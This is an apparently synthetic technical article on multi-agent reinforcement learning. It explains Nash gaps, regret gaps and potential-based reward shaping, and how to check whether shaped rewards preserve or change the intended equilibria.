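# Checking whether the equilibria of shaped multi-agent rewards match the intended objective

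## Shaped rewards, equilibria and what a match means

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents in one environment each learn by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Designers often use reward shaping, which means training the agents on a reward that differs from the payoffs the designers ultimately care about. For example, they may add a term that gives earlier feedback, or reward an agent for leaving something to the others.

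With a single agent, the main risk is that it collects the extra reward and neglects the task. With several agents, each agent's best behaviour depends on what the others do, so changing the rewards creates a new game with its own stable outcomes, called equilibria. The designer must also check whether these equilibria are the intended ones.

### Markov games and best responses

The usual model is the Markov game, also known as a stochastic game. At every step, all agents see the current state and choose their actions at the same time. Their joint action determines each agent's reward and, possibly with some randomness, the next state. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) defines a game with $n$ agents by a set of states $\mathcal S$, a set of joint actions $\mathcal A=\mathcal A_1\times\dots\times\mathcal A_n$, the probabilities $P$ of each next state, a reward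 function $r_i$ for each agent $i$, the distribution $\nu_0$ of the first state, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Shaping changes only the functions $r_i$, so the intended game, with the designer's payoffs, and the shaped game, with the training rewards, have the same states, actions and transitions.

A policy $\pi_i$ gives the probabilities with which agent $i$ picks its actions in each state. The joint policy $\pi$ collects the policies of all agents, and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for everyone's policy except agent $i$'s. An agent's return is the discounted sum of its rewards over an episode, and its value is the return it can expect:

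$$V_i^{\pi}=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_i(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Now freeze every policy but one. The remaining agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem, because its co-players have become a fixed part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that this reduction is exact for frozen co-players and fails when they are learning too. An optimal solution of the single-agent problem is a best response:

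$$\mathrm{BR}_i(\pi_{-i})=\arg\max_{\pi_i'}V_i^{\pi_i',\pi_{-i}}.$$

A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium when the agents randomise independently and $\pi_i\in\mathrm{BR}_i(\pi_{-i})$ for every $i$, so that no agent gains by changing its policy alone. Trained policies seldom meet this condition exactly. The Nash gap measures how far they are from it, as the largest gain still open to any one agent:

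$$\mathrm{NashGap}(\pi)=\max_i\Big(\max_{\pi_i'}V_i^{\pi_i',\pi_{-i}}-V_i^{\pi}\Big).$$

The gap is zero at a Nash equilibrium. An approximate, or $\varepsilon$-Nash, equilibrium is a set of independent policies whose gap is at most $\varepsilon$. Bergerault and colleagues distinguish this gap from the value gap, $\max_i(V_i^{\pi^E}-V_i^{\pi})$, which is the most that any agent's return under $\pi$ falls short of its return under a reference policy $\pi^E$ when nobody deviates.

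### The prisoner's dilemma

The smallest useful test case is the prisoner's dilemma, a Markov game with one state and one step. Two agents each cooperate or defect. Each cell gives the row agent's payoff, then the column agent's, then social welfare, the sum of the two.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 (welfare 6) | 0, 5 (welfare 5) |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 (welfare 5) | 1, 1 (welfare 2) |

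An agent facing a cooperator gets a reward of 5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating. An agent facing a defector gets 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Defection is the better reply in both cases, and the game is symmetric, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. It has the lowest welfare of the four outcomes.

The Nash gap and the value gap rank the outcomes in opposite orders. Mutual cooperation has a Nash gap of 2, since either agent could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. Mutual defection has a Nash gap of 0, but its value gap relative to mutual cooperation is 2.

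These results hold for a single round. If the agents play repeatedly and can remember the last move, there are more policies and possibly more equilibria. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates first and then copies the other agent's previous move. Against it, steady cooperation is worth $3/(1-\gamma)$, and alternating between defection and cooperation is worth $5/(1-\gamma^2)$. At $\gamma=0.6$ these are 7.5 and about 7.81, so alternation is better, as Garrido-Merchán also finds by solving the problem as a two-state decision process. From $\gamma=2/3$ upwards, cooperation is at least as good as alternation, and a pair of tit-for-tat players is an equilibrium. Anyone making a claim about the equilibria of a shaped reward therefore needs to state what the policies may remember.

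### Correlated equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium the agents randomise separately. A correlated equilibrium allows a common signal to link their actions. Suppose a mediator draws a joint action $a$ from a distribution $\sigma$ and privately tells each agent its own part. With $u_i$ for the payoff of agent $i$ in a one-step game, $\sigma$ is a correlated equilibrium if, for every agent and every rule $\phi_i$ that replaces recommended actions by others,

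$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\sigma}\big[u_i(\phi_i(a_i),a_{-i})\big]\le\mathbb E_{a\sim\sigma}\big[u_i(a)\big].$$

This means that nobody gains by disobeying a recommendation after hearing it. Garrido-Merchán uses the game of chicken as an example, where two drivers each swerve or go straight. Both earn 6 if both swerve, and both earn 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver earns 2 and the other earns 7. The best Nash equilibrium has a total welfare of about 9.33. Now suppose a mediator tells both drivers to swerve half the time, and otherwise tells one to go straight and the other to swerve, choosing each driver equally often. This raises welfare to 10.5. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, and prefers 7 to 6. A driver told to swerve expects 14/3 either way, so has no reason to disobey.

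A coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker condition, requiring only that no agent would rather commit to one fixed action before hearing the recommendation. If learners' average regret about fixed actions goes to zero, their average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. No general result of this kind exists for Nash equilibria, so a check that covers only Nash equilibria may miss what the learners reach. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, all three concepts agree because defection is better whatever the other agent does.

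### Why designers change rewards

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists the common defects of a task's own reward, $R$. It may arrive rarely, as when a robot arm is rewarded only after reaching for, grasping and placing an object. It may come long after the action that earned it, or rate a whole episode rather than individual decisions. It may also be a poor proxy for what the designer wants. Adding a term $F$ gives the agent guidance along the way, so the agent trains on $R+F$, but the designer still judges it on $R$. This guidance can mislead the agent. In a 1998 case that Bahrpeyma retells, feedback for progress led an agent on a bicycle to circle repeatedly, collecting the feedback without ever reaching the goal.

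Teams also have a credit assignment problem, because a shared score does not show what each agent contributed. One remedy is the difference reward, which gives each agent the team's result minus the result without that agent. In a warehouse example from Garrido-Merchán, three agents together shift 36 pallets and the first two alone shift 26, so the third receives 10. The same calculation gives the other two 20 each. The rewards add up to 50 although the team shifted only 36 pallets, so the sum of the shaped rewards does not measure the team's output.

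In social dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma, agents can receive prompt and accurate feedback and still end at mutual defection because their payoffs lead them there, so better guidance towards the same payoffs does not help.

Shaping therefore has two aims. One is to speed up learning while keeping the original equilibria. Potential-based shaping, which adds the discounted potential of the next state minus that of the current one, is meant to do this. So is *ARMS* (2026), a method for learning a shaped reward when the task's own feedback is sparse. Bahrpeyma notes that the relevant guarantee with several agents is that the equilibria stay consistent. The single-agent guarantee, that the optimal policy stays the same, is no longer enough.

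The other aim is to move the equilibria to better outcomes. Road tolls are the textbook case. Suppose one unit of traffic can take a road with a fixed travel cost of 1 or a road whose cost equals the share $x$ of traffic on it. Selfish drivers all take the second road, and the total cost is 1. A toll of $x$ raises each driver's cost on that road to $2x$, so drivers split evenly and the total cost, excluding tolls, falls to 0.75. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) changes the prisoner's dilemma in a similar way with a method named DRIVE, which swaps the payoffs of the lone defector and the lone cooperator. With the numbers above, the defector then gets 0 and the cooperator gets 5. Cooperating now earns 3 rather than 0 if the partner cooperates and 5 rather than 1 if the partner defects, so it is the dominant choice. Reward exchange, in which agents give one another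 fixed shares of their rewards, also aims to move the equilibria. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) has the same aim and infers its reward function from trajectories ranked by how well the whole system holds up.

Shaping that provably keeps every equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma also keeps mutual defection, which is a good result if the aim is to preserve the game's equilibria and a bad one if the aim is to change them. We can't determine from a learning curve whether shaping has preserved or changed the equilibria, because returns may rise faster when the agents have better guidance or when they are now playing an easier game.

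### What counts as a match

When shaping is meant only to speed up learning, a match means that the shaped game and the intended game have the same set of equilibria. If the shaping is meant to change the outcome, a match means that every equilibrium of the shaped game is one the designer wants when it is scored with the intended rewards.

Han, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Game Changer Problem*, give the second requirement a strict form. A designer picks a target joint action $a^\dagger$ and rewrites the payoff table from $\mathcal R^o$ to $\mathcal R$, using only values from a fixed list, so as to solve

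$$\max_{a^\dagger}\max_{\mathcal R}\;V(a^\dagger)-\|\mathcal R-\mathcal R^o\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathcal S(\mathcal R)=\{a^\dagger\}.$$

$V$ is the designer's valuation, which need not be the sum of the players' payoffs. The norm adds up the changes to the table, and the constraint makes the target the only equilibrium. When payoffs need not sum to zero, the method makes each target action strictly dominant. In the prisoner's dilemma with whole-number payoffs, cooperation must gain 3 relative to defection against a cooperator (from 2 below to 1 above) and 2 against a defector (from 1 below to 1 above). The total change is therefore 5 for each agent, or 10 for both.

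A shaped reward can fall short of a match in four ways.

**A wanted equilibrium disappears.** In the stag hunt, two hunters earn 4 each if both go for the stag, a hunter who goes for a hare earns 3 regardless, and a lone stag hunter earns 1. Both joint stag hunting and joint hare hunting are equilibria. Suppose a designer adds 2 for every hare, because hares are common and give the learners frequent feedback. A hare is now worth 5, so each hunter prefers it whatever the other does, and joint stag hunting, the better equilibrium, is no longer an equilibrium. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) includes a proof that its penalty does not remove the competitive equilibrium in this way. The penalty depends on how differently an agent acts after a defecting move and after a cooperative one, since collusion by threat of retaliation needs such a difference. An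 agent that plays its one-round equilibrium action whatever happened before incurs no penalty, so the competitive equilibrium remains a fixed point of learning with the shaped reward. The proof does not establish which other equilibria the shaped game has.

**An unwanted equilibrium appears.** In *The Shared Reward Dilemma*, Cuesta, Jiménez and colleagues (2007) studied groups who play the prisoner's dilemma in pairs while an outside body divides a fixed reward equally among all cooperators. They describe the result as a new dilemma, because each cooperator receives little when many cooperate. With only two agents and a reward of 2, the best response to a cooperator is still to defect, which gives 5 instead of 4, but the best response to a defector is now to cooperate, which gives 2 instead of 1. Mutual defection is therefore no longer an equilibrium, but there are two new equilibria in which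 one agent cooperates and the other exploits it. A reward above 4 would have prevented this by making cooperation dominant.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports a similar outcome for a different reward change. When one of two language-model agents received the sum of both payoffs, the equilibrium shifted to that agent cooperating and the other defecting. The payoffs in the table above give the same result: the agent with the summed reward always prefers to cooperate, so its partner defects and gets 5 while it gets 0. Whether this is an improvement depends on the measure, since welfare rises from 2 to 5 but the worse-off agent's payoff falls from 1 to 0. A designer has to choose the measure before running the check, because almost any equilibrium can pass if the measure is chosen afterward.

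**A wanted equilibrium exists alongside bad ones.** If a lone defector is fined 2.5 and the other payoffs stay the same, defecting against a cooperator yields 2.5, less than the 3 for cooperating, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, since an agent who cooperates alone still gets 0. The outcome then depends on equilibrium selection, meaning which equilibrium the learning process reaches. In *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026), agents that learned without a bonus tended towards the socially worse equilibrium, and a bonus led them to the best one more often. This is useful evidence about learning, but it does not show that the bonus removed the worse equilibrium.

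**The equilibria look good only under the shaped reward.** Suppose defection means taking a large harvest from a shared stock, and the designer adds a reward of 3 for each large harvest, treating it as a sign of progress. Mutual defection is still the only equilibrium, but the agents now collect 4 each. Their total of 8 is higher than the total for any outcome of the intended game, yet their intended welfare is still 2. This would look like a success if only the average training reward were reported.

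The last failure is harder to detect when a learned reward replaces the original. If the original reward remains in the sum, a designer can log it separately. If it is replaced, as Bahrpeyma argues, preserving the original solution is undefined unless an explicit construction relates the two rewards. The designer then has to supply the intended score from outside, for example as a welfare measure or a human judgement.

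### Which reward the agents pursue once deployed

A frozen policy does not use a reward when it acts. The reward matters again when somebody changes the policy, for instance by training it further or replacing it with one that has a higher payoff. Which reward deployed agents pursue therefore depends on who can make such changes and which payoffs they will use to judge the result.

When a team has one owner, as a warehouse fleet does, the owner can keep the shaped rewards in every later round of training. The equilibria that matter are then those of the shaped game, and the test is to find them and score them with the intended rewards. A robot's ability to raise its individual payoff by defecting is not a threat if nobody will ever train it to defect.

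In an open system, members have their own payoffs. With the DRIVE payoffs, mutual cooperation has a Nash gap of 0 in the shaped game, but its gap in the members' own payoffs is still 2, as it was before shaping. An owner who notices this can replace a cooperating agent with a defecting one and collect 5. The test for such a system is whether the trained joint policy is at least an approximate equilibrium of the game with the members' own rewards. The agents in *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* seem closer to this case, since they act for human principals. The bonus guides an agent's learning but does not necessarily make its principal better off.

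A shaped reward can also become part of the members' real payoffs, if someone pays it. A toll, for example, affects drivers whether or not they approve of its purpose, and it keeps shifting traffic after the designer has left. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) criticises much of the shaping literature for relying on an innate disposition of the agents and often not explaining where the additional rewards come from. It proposes instead that agents voluntarily transfer some of their actual game rewards to one another. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) likewise treats reward exchange as a contract over future rewards. The shaped game describes the deployed system, and its equilibria are the right ones to test, only if such payments continue after training because the members honour them or someone can enforce them.

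Many systems will be mixed, with a core of agents that keep their shaped rewards and newcomers that do not. It is then hard to predict the newcomers' behaviour from equilibria of the shaped game, or the core's behaviour from equilibria of the unshaped game. A more direct test is to freeze the core agents' policies and train a deviator against them, which is an agent that maximises its own return. In the prisoner's dilemma, a deviator facing an agent that always cooperates earns 5 and leaves its partner with 0.

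## Why high returns do not show that a policy is an equilibrium

Researchers usually evaluate trained agents by running them together for many episodes and averaging their returns. This average measures how well the agents do when they all follow their trained policies. The policies form an equilibrium only if no agent could earn more by changing its policy while the others keep theirs, and ordinary evaluation does not test such changes.

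The clearest proofs that this matters come from multi-agent imitation learning, where agents copy an expert's demonstrations instead of learning from a reward. A learner can match the expert perfectly on the usual measures and still be far from an equilibrium.

### The value gap and the regret gap

*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) studies a mediator that recommends an action to each agent, as a navigation app recommends routes to drivers. The mediator learns from an expert, such as an earlier version of the app. Some drivers follow every recommendation, while others take a different route if it suits them better.

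Let $\pi$ be the learner's joint policy, $\pi^E$ the expert's, and $V_i(\pi)$ the return that agent $i$ can expect when everyone follows $\pi$. In this notation the value gap is $\max_i\big(V_i(\pi^E)-V_i(\pi)\big)$. If it is zero, no agent does worse than under the expert, provided that everyone follows the recommendations. Now let $\phi_i$ be a rule by which agent $i$ replaces recommended actions with others, and let $V_i(\pi,\phi_i)$ be its return when it alone does so. The regret of $\pi$ is the most that any agent could gain in this way:

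$$\mathcal R(\pi)=\max_i\max_{\phi_i}\big(V_i(\pi,\phi_i)-V_i(\pi)\big).$$

The regret gap is $\mathcal R(\pi)-\mathcal R(\pi^E)$, the learner's regret minus the expert's. If the agents randomise independently and may deviate in any way, regret equals the Nash gap. If the mediator correlates their actions, zero regret means that the policy is a correlated equilibrium. An expert at an exact equilibrium has no regret, so the regret gap then equals the learner's regret.

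With a single agent, the value gap and the regret gap are equal. The agent's regret is the optimal return minus its actual return, and the optimal return is the same for learner and expert, so it cancels when their regrets are subtracted. With several agents, the highest return an agent can get by deviating depends on how its co-players respond, so this term does not cancel.

### What ordinary evaluation never observes

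Tang and colleagues split the gain from a deviation into three terms:

$$V_i(\pi,\phi_i)-V_i(\pi)=\underbrace{V_i(\pi,\phi_i)-V_i(\pi^E,\phi_i)}_{\text{I}}+\underbrace{V_i(\pi^E,\phi_i)-V_i(\pi^E)}_{\text{II}}+\underbrace{V_i(\pi^E)-V_i(\pi)}_{\text{III}}.$$

Term III compares the expert with the learner when nobody deviates. Its maximum over the agents is the value gap, and average returns are enough to estimate it. Term II is the gain from deviating against the expert. This gain cannot be positive if the expert is at an equilibrium.

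Term I compares what a deviating agent earns when the others follow the learner's policies with what it would earn if they followed the expert's. Ordinary evaluation does not measure this term, because doing so requires episodes in which an agent deviates. Term I can be large even when term III is small, since a deviation can take the agents to states they otherwise never visit.

### A perfect copy with a large regret

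Tang and colleagues show in Theorem 4.3 how large term I can become. They construct a game of $H$ steps in which two agents, each with three actions, always receive the same reward. An upper path gives a reward of 1 per step from the third step onwards, and a lower path gives no reward.

In the start state, the expert recommends action 1 to both agents, which leads to the lower path. If agent 1 plays action 2 instead, the agents reach a junction. From there, they can reach the upper path if agent 1 plays action 2 and agent 2 plays action 1. But the expert recommends action 3 to both agents at the junction, so neither can reach the upper path by deviating alone. The expert's policy is therefore an equilibrium, with a return of 0.

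The learner recommends action 1 to both agents at the junction and copies the expert everywhere else. Agents following either policy never visit the junction, so the learner and expert have the same frequencies of states and joint actions. Their returns are therefore equal under any reward.

Suppose agent 1 plays action 2 both in the start state and at the junction. Under the learner's policies, agent 2 responds with action 1, and they collect a reward of 1 in each of the remaining $H-2$ steps. Under the expert's policies, the same deviation earns 0. Term I is then $H-2$, and terms II and III are 0. When $H = 100$, the value gap is 0 and the regret is 98. More demonstrations would not help, because none would include the junction.

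The deviation in this game benefits both agents, so the example establishes only that the learner is not at an equilibrium. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, give a three-state example in which one agent's gain is the other's loss. Agent 2 chooses between a safe state, where both earn 0, and a contest that is worth 1 to agent 1 if both play it well. At equilibrium agent 2 avoids the contest, so the demonstrations contain no play from it, and a learner that copies agent 1 has to guess what to do there. Agent 2 can then enter the contest and exploit a bad guess. For every algorithm that learns only from fixed demonstrations, there is a game in which the expected Nash gap is at least $(H-1)/60$. (For these two-player games they add up both agents' possible gains instead of taking the larger one.)

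Entering the contest would be a mistake against the expert, so a tester who tries only deviations that make sense against a competent opponent would miss this weakness. To find it, the tester needs to optimise the deviator against the trained policies themselves.

Knowing the environment's transitions does not solve the problem. In the example from Tang and colleagues, a learner with this knowledge could steer back towards the expert's path. But *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) constructs a zero-sum game in which it does not help. Even a learner that also reproduces the expert's state frequencies exactly can have an expected Nash gap of at least $1/(1-\gamma)$.

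### Rare states and generalisation

The problem is milder, but does not disappear, when the expert visits every state at least occasionally. Suppose the expert spends at least a share $\beta$ of its play in each state, the learner's average error on that play is $\varepsilon$, and a one-step deviation changes an agent's expected return by at most $u$ if everyone then follows the expert. Tang and colleagues prove that direct copying then has a regret gap of order at most $\varepsilon uH/\beta$, and they give a game that reaches this order.

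The division by $\beta$ is there because a deviator chooses which states to visit. A state that makes up a thousandth of normal play has almost no weight in the average return, so agents can behave badly in it without any visible effect on their returns. But a deviator may be able to reach that state in every episode.

These constructions treat every state as unrelated to the others, but neural networks generalise between similar states, so agents might act sensibly in states they have never visited. Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, analyse this possibility for games in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features. In these games, the amount of data a learner needs depends on how well the demonstrations cover the features, and this coverage can be good even if a deviation leads to unseen states. The features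 must still distinguish situations that require different actions. Features that are identical everywhere give perfect coverage but can describe almost no interesting game. Generalisation can therefore reduce term I, but a designer has to test whether it has done so.

### When equal regret implies equal returns

The converse does hold under a strong condition. Tang and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.1 that if every deviation is allowed and the regret gap is at most zero for every reward function, then the learner's returns equal the expert's under every reward function.

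The proof uses a reward of $-1$ for one joint action in one state and 0 for everything else. A deviator can always avoid the penalty, so regret is the expected number of times the agents incur it. The learner therefore cannot take that joint action in that state more often than the expert does. This is true of every state and joint action, and the frequencies have the same total for both policies, so each frequency must be the same for both.

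A designer usually has a single intended reward. Theorem 4.2 shows that, for a single reward, a regret gap of 0 does not imply a value gap of 0. Suppose two agents each earn 1 if they both choose the first action, 2 if they both choose the second, and 0 if they choose differently. Both ways of matching are equilibria. If the expert plays the equilibrium that earns 2 and the learner plays the one that earns 1, the regret gap is 0 but the value gap is 1.

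### When matching does recover an equilibrium

Bergerault and colleagues show that a learner that copies an expert has a Nash gap of 0 if the expert visits every state and the learner matches the frequency of every joint action in every state. Dividing the frequency of an action in a state by the frequency of the state gives the probability of choosing that action there, so the learner's policy is identical to the expert's.

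Both conditions are necessary. The junction game violates the first, because the expert never visits the junction. For the second, Bergerault and colleagues construct a cooperative game with three states that the agents visit whatever they do. The expert always has both agents choose the same action, and its average reward per step is 2/3. The learner always has them choose different actions, which gives each of them a reward of −1 per step. Both policies spend a third of their time in each state, so comparing visited states would not reveal the learner's failure. Agent 2 could switch to the expert's action and gain $\frac{5/3}{1-\gamma}$, or about 16.7 at $\gamma=0.9$. Comparing average returns would reveal the failure, because the value gap is equally large.

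In practice, matching is never exact, so it would be useful to convert a measured error directly into a statement about the Nash gap. One such conversion is to compute the smallest Nash gap compatible with a given matching error. Bergerault and colleagues prove that this is PPAD-hard, even for one-step games between two agents with known payoffs. It is therefore at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which researchers believe no efficient general method exists.

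The result does not imply that checking one particular policy is equally hard. If the game is small and known, standard single-agent methods can efficiently find a best response while the co-players' policies are held fixed.

There is an easy upper bound when every expert policy is dominant, meaning that it is a best response to anything the others might do. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average difference between an agent's action probabilities and the expert's, summed over actions, in the states that the expert visits, for the agent with the largest difference. With $n$ agents and rewards between $-1$ and 1,

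$$\mathrm{NashGap}(\pi)\le\frac{2n\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Dominance helps because the expert's own policy is always one of the best replies, so there is no need to search for the best deviation. For two agents at $\gamma=0.9$, an error of $\varepsilon$ gives a bound of $400\varepsilon$ on the gap. With an error of 0.001, the gap is at most 0.4. With an error of 0.05, the bound is 20, which is useless because no gap in such a game can exceed 20.

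For other games, Bergerault and colleagues add a term for how far an agent's best response moves when its co-players' policies change slightly. If a tiny change can make a completely different policy optimal, the bound again guarantees nothing. In their simulated game of tag on a six-square grid, this sensitivity and the Nash gap tended to rise together as the imitation errors grew. Rewarding the agents for randomising tended to lower the sensitivity, but does not necessarily lower the Nash gap.

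### What carries over to shaped rewards

These results are all about imitation, and none of the experiments trained agents on a shaped reward. The parts that compare two joint policies within one game still carry over, because they do not depend on where the policies came from. A designer can let $\pi^E$ be the target equilibrium and $\pi$ the policies trained with the shaped reward. The three-term decomposition then holds, and, as in the junction game, the trained agents may match the target's returns and visited states exactly and still have a regret that grows with the horizon.

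The bound for dominant strategies also applies to shaped games. If shaping makes the target policies dominant, as the payoff swap in DRIVE does for cooperation in the one-round prisoner's dilemma, small errors in the trained policies cause only a small Nash gap in the shaped game. The bound does not guarantee a small gap under the agents' original payoffs, where cooperation is not dominant.

The impossibility results for learners do not apply here, because they assume a learner that has only a fixed set of demonstrations and never sees a reward. Someone who shapes rewards typically has a simulator and can compute both the shaped and the intended reward, so they can train a deviator, send it into unvisited states and estimate the missing term. Reinforcement learners also explore during training and may have learned to act well in states that they later avoid, but what they learned there suited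 the shaped reward and their co-players at the time.

A policy also has two Nash gaps under shaping, one in the intended game and one in the shaped game, and they can differ, as they do under DRIVE. Tang and colleagues give an example of this with an inferred reward in the matching game above, where the payoffs are 1 and 2. Suppose an algorithm watches an expert always choose the first action and infers a reward of 1 for either match. If both agents then choose at random with equal probability, they are at an equilibrium of the inferred game, since each earns 0.5 whichever action it chooses. Under the true payoffs each earns 0.75, but either could earn 1 by always choosing the second action while the other kept choosing at random. The Nash gap is therefore 0 under the inferred reward and 0.25 under the true one.

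### Equilibria with poor returns

Measuring only the Nash gap would be equally wrong, because the gap is 0 for mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. If the agents play that game forever at $\gamma=0.9$, each gets a discounted return of 10 when both always defect and 30 when both always cooperate. Yet neither agent can increase its return by changing its own policy while the other always defects.

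The expert in the junction game has the same weakness. Its return is 0, although both agents could earn $H-2$ if they took the upper path together. Its regret is also 0, because both agents would have to change their policies to reach that path, and regret only covers changes by one agent. A learner that copies the expert in every state, including the junction, therefore has a regret gap of 0 and a return of 0.

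### Reading returns and Nash gaps together

A full check needs both measurements under both rewards.

| | Intended reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Return** | How good the outcome is by the designer's standard, as long as nobody deviates | How much the agents collect of what they were trained on, which may include bonuses of no value to the designer |
| **Nash gap** | How much an agent could gain by deviating if its owner cares about the original payoffs | How much an agent could still gain under the training reward, and so whether the policies are an equilibrium of the shaped game |

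The four numbers can conflict in the prisoner's dilemma. The table below uses the DRIVE payoff swap and the harvest bonus of 3 for defecting. Returns are per agent for one round.

| Shaping and trained behaviour | Intended return | Shaped return | Intended Nash gap | Shaped Nash gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIVE, both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| DRIVE, both defect | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Harvest bonus, both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
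| Harvest bonus, both defect | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Mutual cooperation under DRIVE is an example of a policy with a high intended return, a zero shaped gap, and a positive intended gap. A single owner can rely on it, but members of an open system still have a reason to defect.

When both agents defect under DRIVE, the intended return is low and the shaped gap is positive, so training has not reached an equilibrium of the shaped game. The low return is therefore not evidence that the shaped game has a bad equilibrium, and the designer should look at the learning process before changing the reward.

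A policy can have a high intended return and still have a positive shaped gap. Agents that cooperate despite the harvest bonus have the same returns as agents that cooperate under DRIVE, but each could gain 5 in training reward by defecting, so more training is likely to end their cooperation. A designer who stopped training early and reported only returns could not tell the two cases apart.

When both agents defect with the harvest bonus, the intended return is low, but the Nash gap is 0 under both the shaped and the intended reward. Only the intended return shows that something is wrong. The problem is the reward, and further training on it will not help.

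The most robust result is a high intended return with a Nash gap of 0 under both rewards, as when both hunters in the unmodified stag hunt go for the stag. Even then, the four numbers describe only the joint policy that training reached, and another run might end with both hunters going for the hare.

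## Proofs that a shaped reward keeps the same equilibria

A designer who adds a reward only to speed up learning can sometimes prove, before any training, that the shaped game and the intended game have exactly the same equilibria. This is a stronger check than a Nash gap, which describes one joint policy at a time. The best-known proof covers potential-based shaping. It applies to every Markov game, but its conditions are easy to violate in practice.

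### A bonus that agents pay back

The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi_i(s)$ for agent $i$, called its potential. A high potential marks a state that looks promising, such as one close to a goal. Whenever play moves from $s$ to $s'$, agent $i$ receives the extra reward

$$F_i(s,s')=\gamma\Phi_i(s')-\Phi_i(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor that the agents themselves use. An agent gains on entering a promising state and pays on leaving it.

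Suppose two agents repeat the prisoner's dilemma forever at $\gamma=0.9$, and the state records their last pair of moves. Mutual cooperation has a potential of 3, and every other state, including the start, has a potential of 0. If both cooperate in the first round, each gains $0.9\times 3=2.7$. If they keep cooperating, each loses $3-2.7=0.3$ in every later round, and these losses have a discounted sum of 2.7. If one of them defects in the second round and they never both cooperate again, each loses 3 in that round, or 2.7 after discounting. In both cases the discounted extra rewards add up to 0.

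### The telescoping proof

The same cancellation happens in every game. Along any sequence of states $s_0,s_1,s_2,\dots$, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi_i(s_{t+1})-\Phi_i(s_t)\big)=-\Phi_i(s_0),$$

because every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If play never ends, the potentials must be bounded and $\gamma$ must be below 1, so that nothing remains at the far end of the sum. Writing $\tilde V_i$ for agent $i$'s value in the shaped game, every joint policy $\pi$ then satisfies

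$$\tilde V_i^{\pi}=V_i^{\pi}-\mathbb E[\Phi_i(s_0)].$$

The agents' policies do not affect the starting state, so the shift is the same constant for every joint policy. It cancels when an agent compares a deviation $\pi_i'$ with its current policy:

$$\tilde V_i^{\pi_i',\pi_{-i}}-\tilde V_i^{\pi}=V_i^{\pi_i',\pi_{-i}}-V_i^{\pi}.$$

A deviation that raises an agent's return in one game therefore raises it by exactly the same amount in the other, so the two games have the same Nash equilibria. Every joint policy also has the same Nash gap in both games, so their approximate equilibria are the same. A designer who uses potential-based shaping correctly needs to measure the return and the Nash gap in only one of the games, because the shaped return is the intended return minus a known constant.

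The extra rewards cancel in every episode, not just on average, so the proof also covers policies with memory and agents who follow a mediator's recommendations. Correlated equilibria therefore stay the same too.

In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved that potential-based shaping keeps the same equilibria in Markov games. Their argument treats one agent at a time, so agents can have different potentials, and some can have none. They add that if an agent cannot see the whole state, its potential may depend on its observations.

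*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014; first published in 2011) reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. It uses a payoff table for each state, which lists the agents' returns from each joint action if everyone plays the equilibrium afterwards. Shaping subtracts $\Phi_i(s)$ from all of agent $i$'s entries in state $s$, so the agent ranks its actions as before.

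Shaping can still change how agents learn. In Q-learning, an agent keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state. Devlin and Kudenko prove that shaping has the same effect on the agent's choices as leaving the rewards unchanged and adding each state's potential to the agent's initial estimates for that state. The potential therefore acts as a first guess and can affect which equilibrium the agents reach. Lu and colleagues note that the equilibrium value of each state would make a good potential, since agents could then choose well by looking one step ahead. But a designer who knew these values would already have solved the game, and would have to choose one equilibrium if there were several.

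### What the necessity result means

Lu and colleagues also prove a converse: if an extra reward is not potential-based, it changes the equilibria of at least one game. In their construction, agent 1 can go from state 1 directly to state 3, where play ends, or take a detour through state 2. The other agents have no influence.

For example, let $\gamma=1$ and suppose a designer adds a reward of 2 for entering state 2 and nothing otherwise. No potential could produce this shaping, because a potential-based reward has the same total on both routes. If the intended reward is 1 for the direct route and 0 for the detour, agent 1 should go directly, but shaping raises the detour's total to 2. In general, let $\Delta$ be the extra reward on the detour minus the extra reward on the direct route. If the intended reward is $\Delta/2$ for the direct route and 0 for the detour, shaping always reverses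 the agent's preference.

Such a reward can still leave the equilibria of some games unchanged. The harvest bonus for defecting, for example, left mutual defection as the only equilibrium of the one-round prisoner's dilemma. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a more general case for a game with known transitions. If the extra reward has the same expected value in every state and for every action, it does not alter the agents' choices, even if it is not potential-based. This may no longer hold if the transitions change.

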